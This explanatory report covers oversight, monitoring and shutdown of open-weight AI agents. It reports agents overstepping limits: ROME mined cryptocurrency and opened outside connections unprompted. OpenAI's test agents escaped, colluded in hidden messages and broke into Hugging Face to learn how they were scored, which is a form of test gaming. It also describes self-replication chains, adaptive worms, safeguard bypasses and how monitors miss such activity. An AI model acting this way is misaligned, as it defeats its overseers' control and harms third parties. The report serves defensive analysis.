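False alarm rates vary just as widely between guards. In another of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, AgentDoG correctly judged 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones, while TS-Guard correctly judged 74.7% of unsafe actions and 94.4% of safe ones. If an agent took 200 safe actions a day, those rates would mean 147 false alarms with AgentDoG and about 11 with TS-Guard. A deployer might see fewer, since ordinary work probably contains fewer borderline cases than a test set, but it should still try a guard on its own logs before letting the guard block anything.

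Zheng and colleagues also put StepGuard in front of a working agent running on an open-weight Qwen model. Across two tests with hostile instructions, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on average, while the share of useful tasks completed fell by 2.8 points. On a test with harmful requests from users, the agent's score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also completed fewer legitimate tasks, down from 70.9% to 52.8%. The insurer's programmers are unlikely to ask for anything malicious, so the first result is more relevant to its coding agent.

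### Cost, skill and actual practice

Monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI runs its slower reasoning model only on material that small, fast classifiers have flagged. In some cases the reasoning model finishes its check later, so that users do not have to wait. The insurer can copy this arrangement, but should delay checks only for actions it can reverse.

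A small deployer will probably find skilled staff harder to get than computing power. Someone has to set the permissions, write the policy, test the monitor and adjust it when the agent gets a new tool. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but few deployers will have that many examples of their own agent misbehaving. The online shop from the previous section has neither the examples nor the staff, so it would need a scaffold that comes with these controls already switched on.

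Even experts do less monitoring than the full set-up requires. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. All of them saw a need to constrain their agents. Some spent a lot of time on this, and one kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Others relied on the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up, and did not seem to know which model it ran on.

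Few of the developers watched their agents at work, and those who did mostly skimmed. The developers put far more effort into planning the job and reviewing the result. Reviewing code after it is written can still come before any harm, as with the insurer's claims software. But many reviewers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

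Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than people can read. How carefully participants checked the work also depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made constant monitoring less necessary. They were also experienced and well equipped, so a typical deployer may well do less monitoring. Internet scans have found model servers with no protection at all.

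### A hundred deployers

To illustrate how much these habits matter, suppose 100 companies run agents on open-weight models, and each agent takes 200 actions a day. One action in 10,000 is harmful. The available monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

Each company that runs the monitor gets about one false alarm a day (0.5% of 200). Its agent attempts a harmful action only once every 50 days, and the monitor misses a fifth of these, so the reviewer sees about 62 false alarms for every real one. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes about 60 hours a year, most of it spent on false alarms, and catches about six harmful actions. That may be worthwhile if one of those actions would have deleted the claims database.

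The company also cannot tell from experience how well its monitor works. Its agent attempts about seven harmful actions a year. If the monitor catches six of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%, and even that calculation assumes that the company finds out about the one it missed. The company can safely test the monitor in a sandbox with made-up harmful actions, but real accidents may look different. Thirty companies that pooled their results would have about 219 real cases a year, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about five percentage points. They would need to share only counts of what their monitors caught and missed, not their full logs.

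Suppose 30 of the 100 companies run the monitor. If harm is spread evenly among all 100, the share of harm that the monitors catch is the detection rate multiplied by the share of companies that run one. There are two harmful actions a day across all the companies, or 730 a year.

| Situation | Companies with the monitor | Detection rate | Share of all harm caught | Harmful actions caught per year |
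|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 80% | 24% | 175 |
| Better monitor | 30 | 95% | 28.5% | 208 |
| Perfect monitor | 30 | 100% | 30% | 219 |
| Twice as many users | 60 | 80% | 48% | 350 |

Doubling the number of companies that run the existing monitor prevents far more harm than perfecting it for those that already run it. Someone who wants to reduce total harm should therefore work on making monitors cheap, easy to install and active by default. A single company has more reason to want the better monitor, which raises its own protection from 80% to 95%, because it gains little when another company installs one.

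The figures are optimistic in some respects. They assume a false alarm rate of 0.5%, but TS-Guard's rate was 5.6% in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. At 5.6%, a reviewer would spend nearly two hours a day on false alarms. The figures also assume that the reviewer stops every harmful action the monitor flags. If tired reviewers approve half of those actions, 30 companies catch 12% of all harm instead of 24%.

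The assumption that harm is spread evenly matters most. Companies that install a monitor probably also set tighter permissions, so their agents may cause less harm even without it. If the 30 companies account for only a tenth of all harm, their monitors catch 8% of the total, and the better monitor raises this to 9.5%. The gain from signing up more companies then depends on which ones join. Adding thirty careless online shops could prevent a lot of harm, but if most of the harm comes from criminals, signing up more honest companies will prevent little of it.

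## Can a model be shut down once its weights are public?

"Shutting down a model" can mean three things. The insurer can stop one running agent by ending the program and canceling the agent's passwords. A company can end a service by no longer answering customers' requests to the model. Withdrawing a model from the world would mean that nobody could run it. Different parties can do each of these, and publishing the weights changes which parties can.

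| Act | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one running agent | The deployer, or the developer by refusing the agent's requests | The deployer, or the host if the deployer rents the model or the machine |
| End a service | The developer | Each host, for its own customers only |
| Withdraw the model from the world | The developer, as long as nobody else has the weights | Nobody |

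Stopping one agent works much the same way for closed and open-weight models. If the developer of a closed model refuses an agent's requests, the scaffold may keep running, but it has no model to choose its next step. The developer can't cut off an agent that runs on downloaded weights, so the deployer or the cloud company that rents out the machine has to stop it. Neither kind of stop reverses what the agent has already done, such as sending an email, and a test that it started may still run all night.

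Ending a service has less effect when several companies offer the same model. If one company hosting gpt-oss-120b on OpenRouter dropped the model, OpenRouter could send the requests to another host, and customers might not notice.

Whether a model can be shut down depends on who has copies of its weights. According to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, OpenAI shelved an unreleased model after it played a part in an attack. OpenAI could do that because it had never published the weights.

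### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

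The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Anthropic had withdrawn the model from all its users until it had repaired the safeguard, and no customer could keep using the earlier version.

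Anthropic complied but disagreed with the order, arguing that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is correct, the order removed Fable 5 for nearly three weeks while other models still had the ability that had caused the alarm.

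If Anthropic had instead published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, anyone could have downloaded them in the three days before the order arrived. The government could still have made Anthropic close its own service and take down the files. It might also have forbidden American companies to run the model, and the insurer would have obeyed. Getting rid of the other copies would have required everyone who had one to agree to delete it or face some kind of enforcement, and many of them would have been abroad.

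The insurer may see this as a reason to choose open weights. If its coding agent had depended on Fable 5, the agent would have stopped working that Friday evening because of a dispute that didn't involve the insurer, whereas an agent running on downloaded weights would have kept working.

### What removal from a model library does

People can copy a popular model within hours of its release. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

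Microsoft (2025) similarly removed the text-to-speech code for its VibeVoice tool from its public repository on 5 September, eleven days after releasing it, because people had used the tool in ways that went against its stated purpose. An account on Hugging Face's *backups* page has since listed VibeVoice files among its models. The account's description includes a request that Hugging Face not delete it.

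Users can also save models in bulk. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that recreate real people's likenesses, after pressure from payment processors. People had used such models to make pornography of others without their consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

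Removing the weights from a download site does not stop an agent whose deployer already has a copy. At most, it interrupts deployers whose servers download the weights each time they start, until those deployers find another source.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports finding 3,471 original derivatives on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, along with 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Because these repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each original, are usually on someone else's account and sometimes in another library altogether, taking down the original leaves most of the supply in place.

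A library could still make a real difference to what is easy to find by acting against a handful of accounts, since three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions in the same data. One of the three, with 936 versions, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. Ease of access seems to matter more than the number of models. Among 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program and library that lets a user install a model with a single command, while only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The growth in new applications began before a sharp rise in the supply of uncensored models and coincided with Ollama's development.

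Removal therefore makes a model harder to get, but how much harder depends on who is looking for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

### California's "full shutdown" clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to build in, before training, the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University, objected that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control a model after releasing it.

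Whether she was right depended on the draft. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an amendment of 20 June limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but the clause also mentioned "a covered model" without that limit, which could have included models already released. The final amendments applied the limit to covered models too.

In the version of the bill that the California Legislature passed, an unmodified copy of a model counted as a derivative. The shutdown duty would not have applied to the insurer's copy, because it would have been a derivative outside the developer's control. A developer could have met the requirement with an off switch for its own servers, even if thousands of copies of its published weights ran elsewhere. The bill's general duty to take reasonable care would have covered the decision to publish. Brookings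 thought a jury might find it careless to release a model with dangerous capabilities without restriction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

If an agent copied itself onto a stranger's server, the developer would not control that copy either. This further gap in the clause received less attention.

### When the agent makes the copies

Researchers have studied for some years whether AI agents could replicate themselves. The UK AI Security Institute broke the task into abilities such as obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines and acquiring money or computing power. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) turned these abilities, along with persistence, into 201 tasks and tested five models on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks with ten attempts at each task. But the test scored each ability separately,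 so it could not show whether an agent could combine them all.

Obtaining the weights should be the hardest part for a closed model, because the developer guards them. But an agent that runs on an open-weight model has the weights on its own machine or can download them.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had agents attempt the whole task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

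| Agent's model | Weights | Successful runs | Rate, excluding refusals | Rate, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 | 19% | 7% |
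| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals. Those are the right ones for an open-weight model, because a hostile deployer can remove the refusals by further training. The lower rates, which include refusals, are more informative for a closed model, because its safety training stays in place.

The best closed model's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single graphics processor. That comparison is rough, partly because Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in only 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. The test setups also differed, since the open-weight agents handed the copying to a second agent, while the closed models did everything in one session.

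A developer that can shut down its own closed model may still be unable to stop other models that it has installed. Anthropic could have stopped Opus 4.6 at any point by refusing requests to it, but the copies of Qwen that Opus had already installed would have kept running because they did not depend on Anthropic.

In a further experiment, the copies also copied themselves. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It installed a copy of itself on a server in the United States, that copy installed another on a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland installed one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human involvement. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

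Such a chain can easily break. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, again excluding refusals. If those rates are independent, only about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three steps without a retry. But a copy that fails can try again, and a single success adds another machine to find and switch off.

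The tests were also easy. Each server had a single planted weakness that was simple to exploit, and none had a company's usual defences. The instructions named the target, whereas a real attacker's agent would have to find one with enough disk space and a powerful enough graphics processor. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck, since few servers on the public internet have suitable hardware.

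The researchers told the agents to copy themselves, so the study measured their ability to do it and left open whether they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. For now, a person is more likely to start the copying deliberately than an agent is to start it unprompted. Once copies are spreading, "there is no single off switch", according to the study, so even the person who started them might not be able to stop them.

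### Worms that run on captured machines

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a separate approach for each machine. The model dated from 2025, ran on one graphics processor and had no special training for the task.

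The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it gained administrator access to 23.1 of them and placed running copies on 20.4, or about 62% of the network. In some runs the copies reached a seventh generation. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

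Most machines on the network could not run the model, so copies of the worm on those machines sent their requests to a machine with a graphics processor. If that machine became unavailable, they could switch to another. No outside company answered the requests, so no developer could refuse them or close an account. Guan and colleagues call such central controls "structurally irrelevant" to stopping the worm. Repairing one machine at a time might not be enough either, since the remaining copies could reinfect repaired machines.

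The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The main runs also skipped an important step, installing the model on captured machines. To save equipment, the researchers supplied the model from a shared pool of processors instead. They tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The results show that the parts can work together, but they give little idea of how far such a worm would get in a well-defended company.

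Even under these conditions, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to do a lot of reasoning for each target and only 44% of attempts to gain full access succeeded. A worm with fixed attacks can spread much faster. Guan and colleagues expect the delay to shrink as models and hardware improve, but for now the slow spread gives defenders time to respond.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the experiment and finds stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. The researchers had deliberately not tried to conceal it. The review also notes that ordinary measures still interrupt the worm's spread: dividing a network into separate parts, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing known flaws. Whoever owns the machines can take all of these measures.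 The insurer could use them to protect its own network without knowing who made the model or started the worm. It could not use them on anyone else's network, so the worm would end only when enough owners had acted.

In the experiment, the agent changed its own code several times after an attempt had failed. The researchers concluded that they could not trust software inside the agent's machines to contain it, so they put the restrictions in the system that ran those machines, where the agent could not reach them. An agent that can edit its scaffold could also disable an off switch inside it. The insurer's switch should therefore cut the power or the network connection from outside.

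### Would anyone notice the files moving?

Some experts doubt that models could spread this way unnoticed, because the files are so large. The Qwen model that Palisade's agents copied most often takes up about 119 gigabytes. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. In the site's article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says he considers it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. He is more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks.

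The objection is convincing for the online shop, or for an office where nobody normally moves files of that size. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes would occupy the whole line for about 16 minutes. But a full copy of the model can run only on a machine with a powerful graphics processor, and companies that own such machines often use them for AI. Air and colleagues point out that large model files and new model servers are routine at those companies. In their tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to install, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Unusual traffic helps defenders only if someone is watching for it and can respond quickly.

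The worm in the other study also avoided much of the problem, because only machines that could run the model needed the weights. The rest received a much smaller program that sent requests to those machines. A defender who looked only for large transfers would have missed most of the copies. But those copies depended on the few machines that ran the model, and isolating all of these at once would have left the others without instructions.

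Smaller models weaken the objection further. Kovacs (2026), in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*, reports that Anthropic's red team, which looks for ways to misuse AI, found in experiments that cheap TV boxes can run capable AI models. The team warns that small models may soon be able to spread across such devices on their own. This is a forecast, and models of this size are much weaker than the ones that did best in Palisade's tests. If it comes true, many copies will be in homes, on devices that nobody monitors. An owner could stop a copy by unplugging the box, but would first have to know it was there.

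## What have open-weight agents in use shown so far?

Open-weight models already run on many home connections and rented servers, and some of those servers accept requests from anyone. Researchers can count them from outside but know much less about what agents running on them do. The evidence about behaviour comes mostly from a training run, government and company tests, and a few incidents. The best-documented incidents involved closed models.

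### Servers that answer anyone

Ollama, the program that installs a model with a single command, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to find servers exposed this way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. China had a little over 30% of them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

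Far fewer than 175,108 servers were online at any one time. The scanners saw 36% of the servers only once, and some of those may have been short experiments. A persistent core of about 23,000 servers, or 13%, each appeared in more than 100 observations and together produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. SentinelLABS thinks that most of the security risk lies in this core, because an attacker can rely on those machines staying online. About 5,000 servers combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%. A separate investigation, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, identified about 10,600 exposed servers with high confidence, so the total depends a good deal on when and how someone counts.

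It is harder to say how many of these servers had agents attached. About 84,000 of them (48%) reported that they support tool calling, and SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that they are connected to other software. But the scaffold that would use the tools may run on another machine, or nobody may have installed one. The number of servers that actually powered an agent could therefore be much lower.

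At least 201 servers, about one in 870, used standard prompts that tell the model to drop its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the scanners could read only the prompts that servers disclosed. The count may also miss servers running one of the thousands of derivatives without safety training, since they don't need such a prompt. The figure shows that people use these prompts and reuse each other's, but it is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

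Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, compared with about 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b, and the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which are all old by now. Agents built on them would have been much less capable than those that researchers tested in 2026. The survey also found that 48% of the servers held models in the same compressed format, which adds to the concern that one flaw could affect many deployments at once.

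The insurer's server would not appear in this survey, because it sits inside the company's network and accepts requests only from the company's own scaffold. The scan could find only servers that their owners had left open, by mistake or on purpose, so a million well-run private servers would not have changed the results. The results cannot show what share of deployers monitor their agents, and they are a poor basis for guessing. They do show that careless deployers are common. Tens of thousands of people or companies have run a model for months where a stranger could use it at the owner's expense.

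### ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency

In 2025, teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained a coding agent called ROME. They started from an open-weight Qwen3 model, so they were adapters as well as developers. They trained the agent partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The agent ran its code in sandboxes on Alibaba Cloud.

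*Let It Flow* (2025), the teams' paper on ROME, reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

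The engineers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. They also saw in the model's logs that the agent had started those steps itself. It had opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let an intruder in. It had also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Its task instructions hadn't included either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

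ROME is good evidence that an agent trained from open weights can take harmful actions that nobody requested. It is not evidence about public use, because the agent was still in training and its developers had a sandbox, a firewall, records of every tool call and staff who could start investigating at once. The case also does not show that open-weight models are more prone to this, since OpenAI has found similar behaviour in the training of its closed models. The teams' description does not include the number of episodes, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

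The teams responded by sorting the problems in their logs into categories and adding training examples in which the agent faces a similar incentive to misbehave but acts safely. They later deployed ROME in their own agent program and report that it runs stably there, but the stability of the service doesn't establish how often the agent still oversteps its instructions.

The cloud company ran the firewall, which did not depend on the model. It raised the alarm before the training team noticed anything unusual in its own measurements. But the firewall could not identify the culprit, and the engineers needed the agent's logs as well to rule out a break-in. A small company that trained a downloaded model without keeping such logs might have blamed a hacker, changed its passwords and carried on training. If the insurer uses reinforcement learning to improve its coding agent, it should have its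 permissions and run log in place during training, before the agent starts on real faults.

### Tests with planted instructions

Agent hijacking, in which an agent follows hostile instructions planted in what it reads, is a danger to honest deployers in particular. Tests can compare how well different models resist it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the US frontier models tested. In the simulated environment used for the tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' passwords.

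CAISI's summary gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a deployer would want to know which. The evaluation also grouped models by country rather than by how they were released, and its US models included the open-weight gpt-oss. The announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous, so the government had an interest in the outcome. R1-0528's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can check the finding by running a similar test.

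CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, and far more often against some than others. More capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Choosing a resistant model makes hijacking rarer, but the deployer still needs tight permissions for when it succeeds.

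Publishing weights does not seem to lead inevitably to the weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released on 16 June. According to CAISI, it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's copying experiments. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It cautioned that people who host a model themselves can get around the safeguards. That matters less for hijacking than for misuse, because the insurer wants its agent to resist planted instructions.

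Official tests cover different risks for different models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, CAISI published results on hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and political censorship, but none on hijacking. For the later Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. That result helps a government assess criminal misuse, but a company still wouldn't know from it whether a customer's email could take over its agent. Results also become outdated quickly. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. That was about eight weeks after GLM-5.2.

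### Testing a model for sabotage before release

Hijacking tests measure whether an agent obeys the wrong person. Control protocols are also meant for a model that causes harm of its own accord, and few developers of open-weight models have had outsiders test for that. Thinking Machines did so for its model Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the full weights were available on Hugging Face. Before the release, Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, examined the model for scheming (pursuing hidden goals), sabotage and evaluation awareness (the ability to recognise a test).

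Thinking Machines reports, in a combined summary of work by Apollo and three other outside testers, that they found no capabilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow. It also reports that, where they assessed safeguards, the testers did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

This supports a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that from models already available. It does not establish that an agent based on Inkling won't sabotage its deployer's work, because the comparison is with other open-weight models, and nobody has measured how often those models sabotage work in real use. Evaluation awareness is a further difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

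Apollo's results also do not cover versions that customers fine-tune themselves. There may be many of these, since Axios notes that the company is focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

### Incidents and the models behind them

News reports often describe an agent as "self-hosted" or "open source" when they mean its scaffold. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers, but it can use either a closed model such as Claude or a model on the same machine. A report of an OpenClaw agent deleting someone's emails is evidence about open-weight models only if it says the agent was using one.

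A case from August 2026 does name an open-weight model. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports that Frontier Security, a US start-up, was testing Kimi K3 for defensive work when the model accessed the public internet. The incident led to a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the start-up's test setup was to blame. Using a connection that somebody had left open would show much less than forcing a way out. Outsiders would need the full run log and the test environment's settings to tell which happened. In either case, the incident occurred during a test rather than in actual use.

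There is also some evidence that criminals choose models for their weak safeguards. Forkast, a trade publication, says that security researchers at Unit 42 documented attackers who picked DeepSeek for that reason. But attackers can also use DeepSeek's models through a hosted service, so this does not show that the public weights made a difference.

Victims are even less able to identify the model. They see what the attacking agent does to their systems, and most of those actions would look the same whichever model the agent ran on. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026.

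### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. It then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours had a timeline and a list of the passwords and keys involved. The company could not tell which model the attacking system used, but thought it might be a closed model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

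The agents were OpenAI's, and the company had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to pass the test. Both models were closed and ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, so the company had every advantage that a developer loses by publishing weights.

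The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains a detailed chronology. OpenAI's technical report and the company's shorter public account give these dates for what it noticed and did:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | Did not escalate this to the people who later handled the July alert |
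| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared service failed, and signs that agents had taken it over | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
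| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut network access |
| 23 July | No new alert | Had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights |
| 29 July | One more version of the model still in use | Shut it down |

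The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since the internal team's observation in May. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

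OpenAI already used monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and for most of its internal coding agents. It did not use them in these tests, where they might have worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after using lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. The company now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

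Central hosting therefore made oversight possible but did not guarantee it. Under the four conditions set out earlier, OpenAI could see the agents and could have stopped them at any time, but it failed at judging what it saw. An online shop that ignores its agent's log fails in much the same way, and has fewer people to correct the mistake.

#### What OpenAI could halt

Once OpenAI understood the situation, it acted on a scale that no one could match for an open-weight model. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff closed 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, the company had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

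Even so, it took nine days after the discovery on 20 July to find the last version in use, although every copy was inside one company.

#### What the logs made it possible to reconstruct

OpenAI had also recorded the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages. It gave some of this material to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly from a single week. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

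The investigators even found evidence of a motive in the logs. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face's record of the agents' actions could show which files they had taken, but the investigators could hardly have worked out the motive from it.

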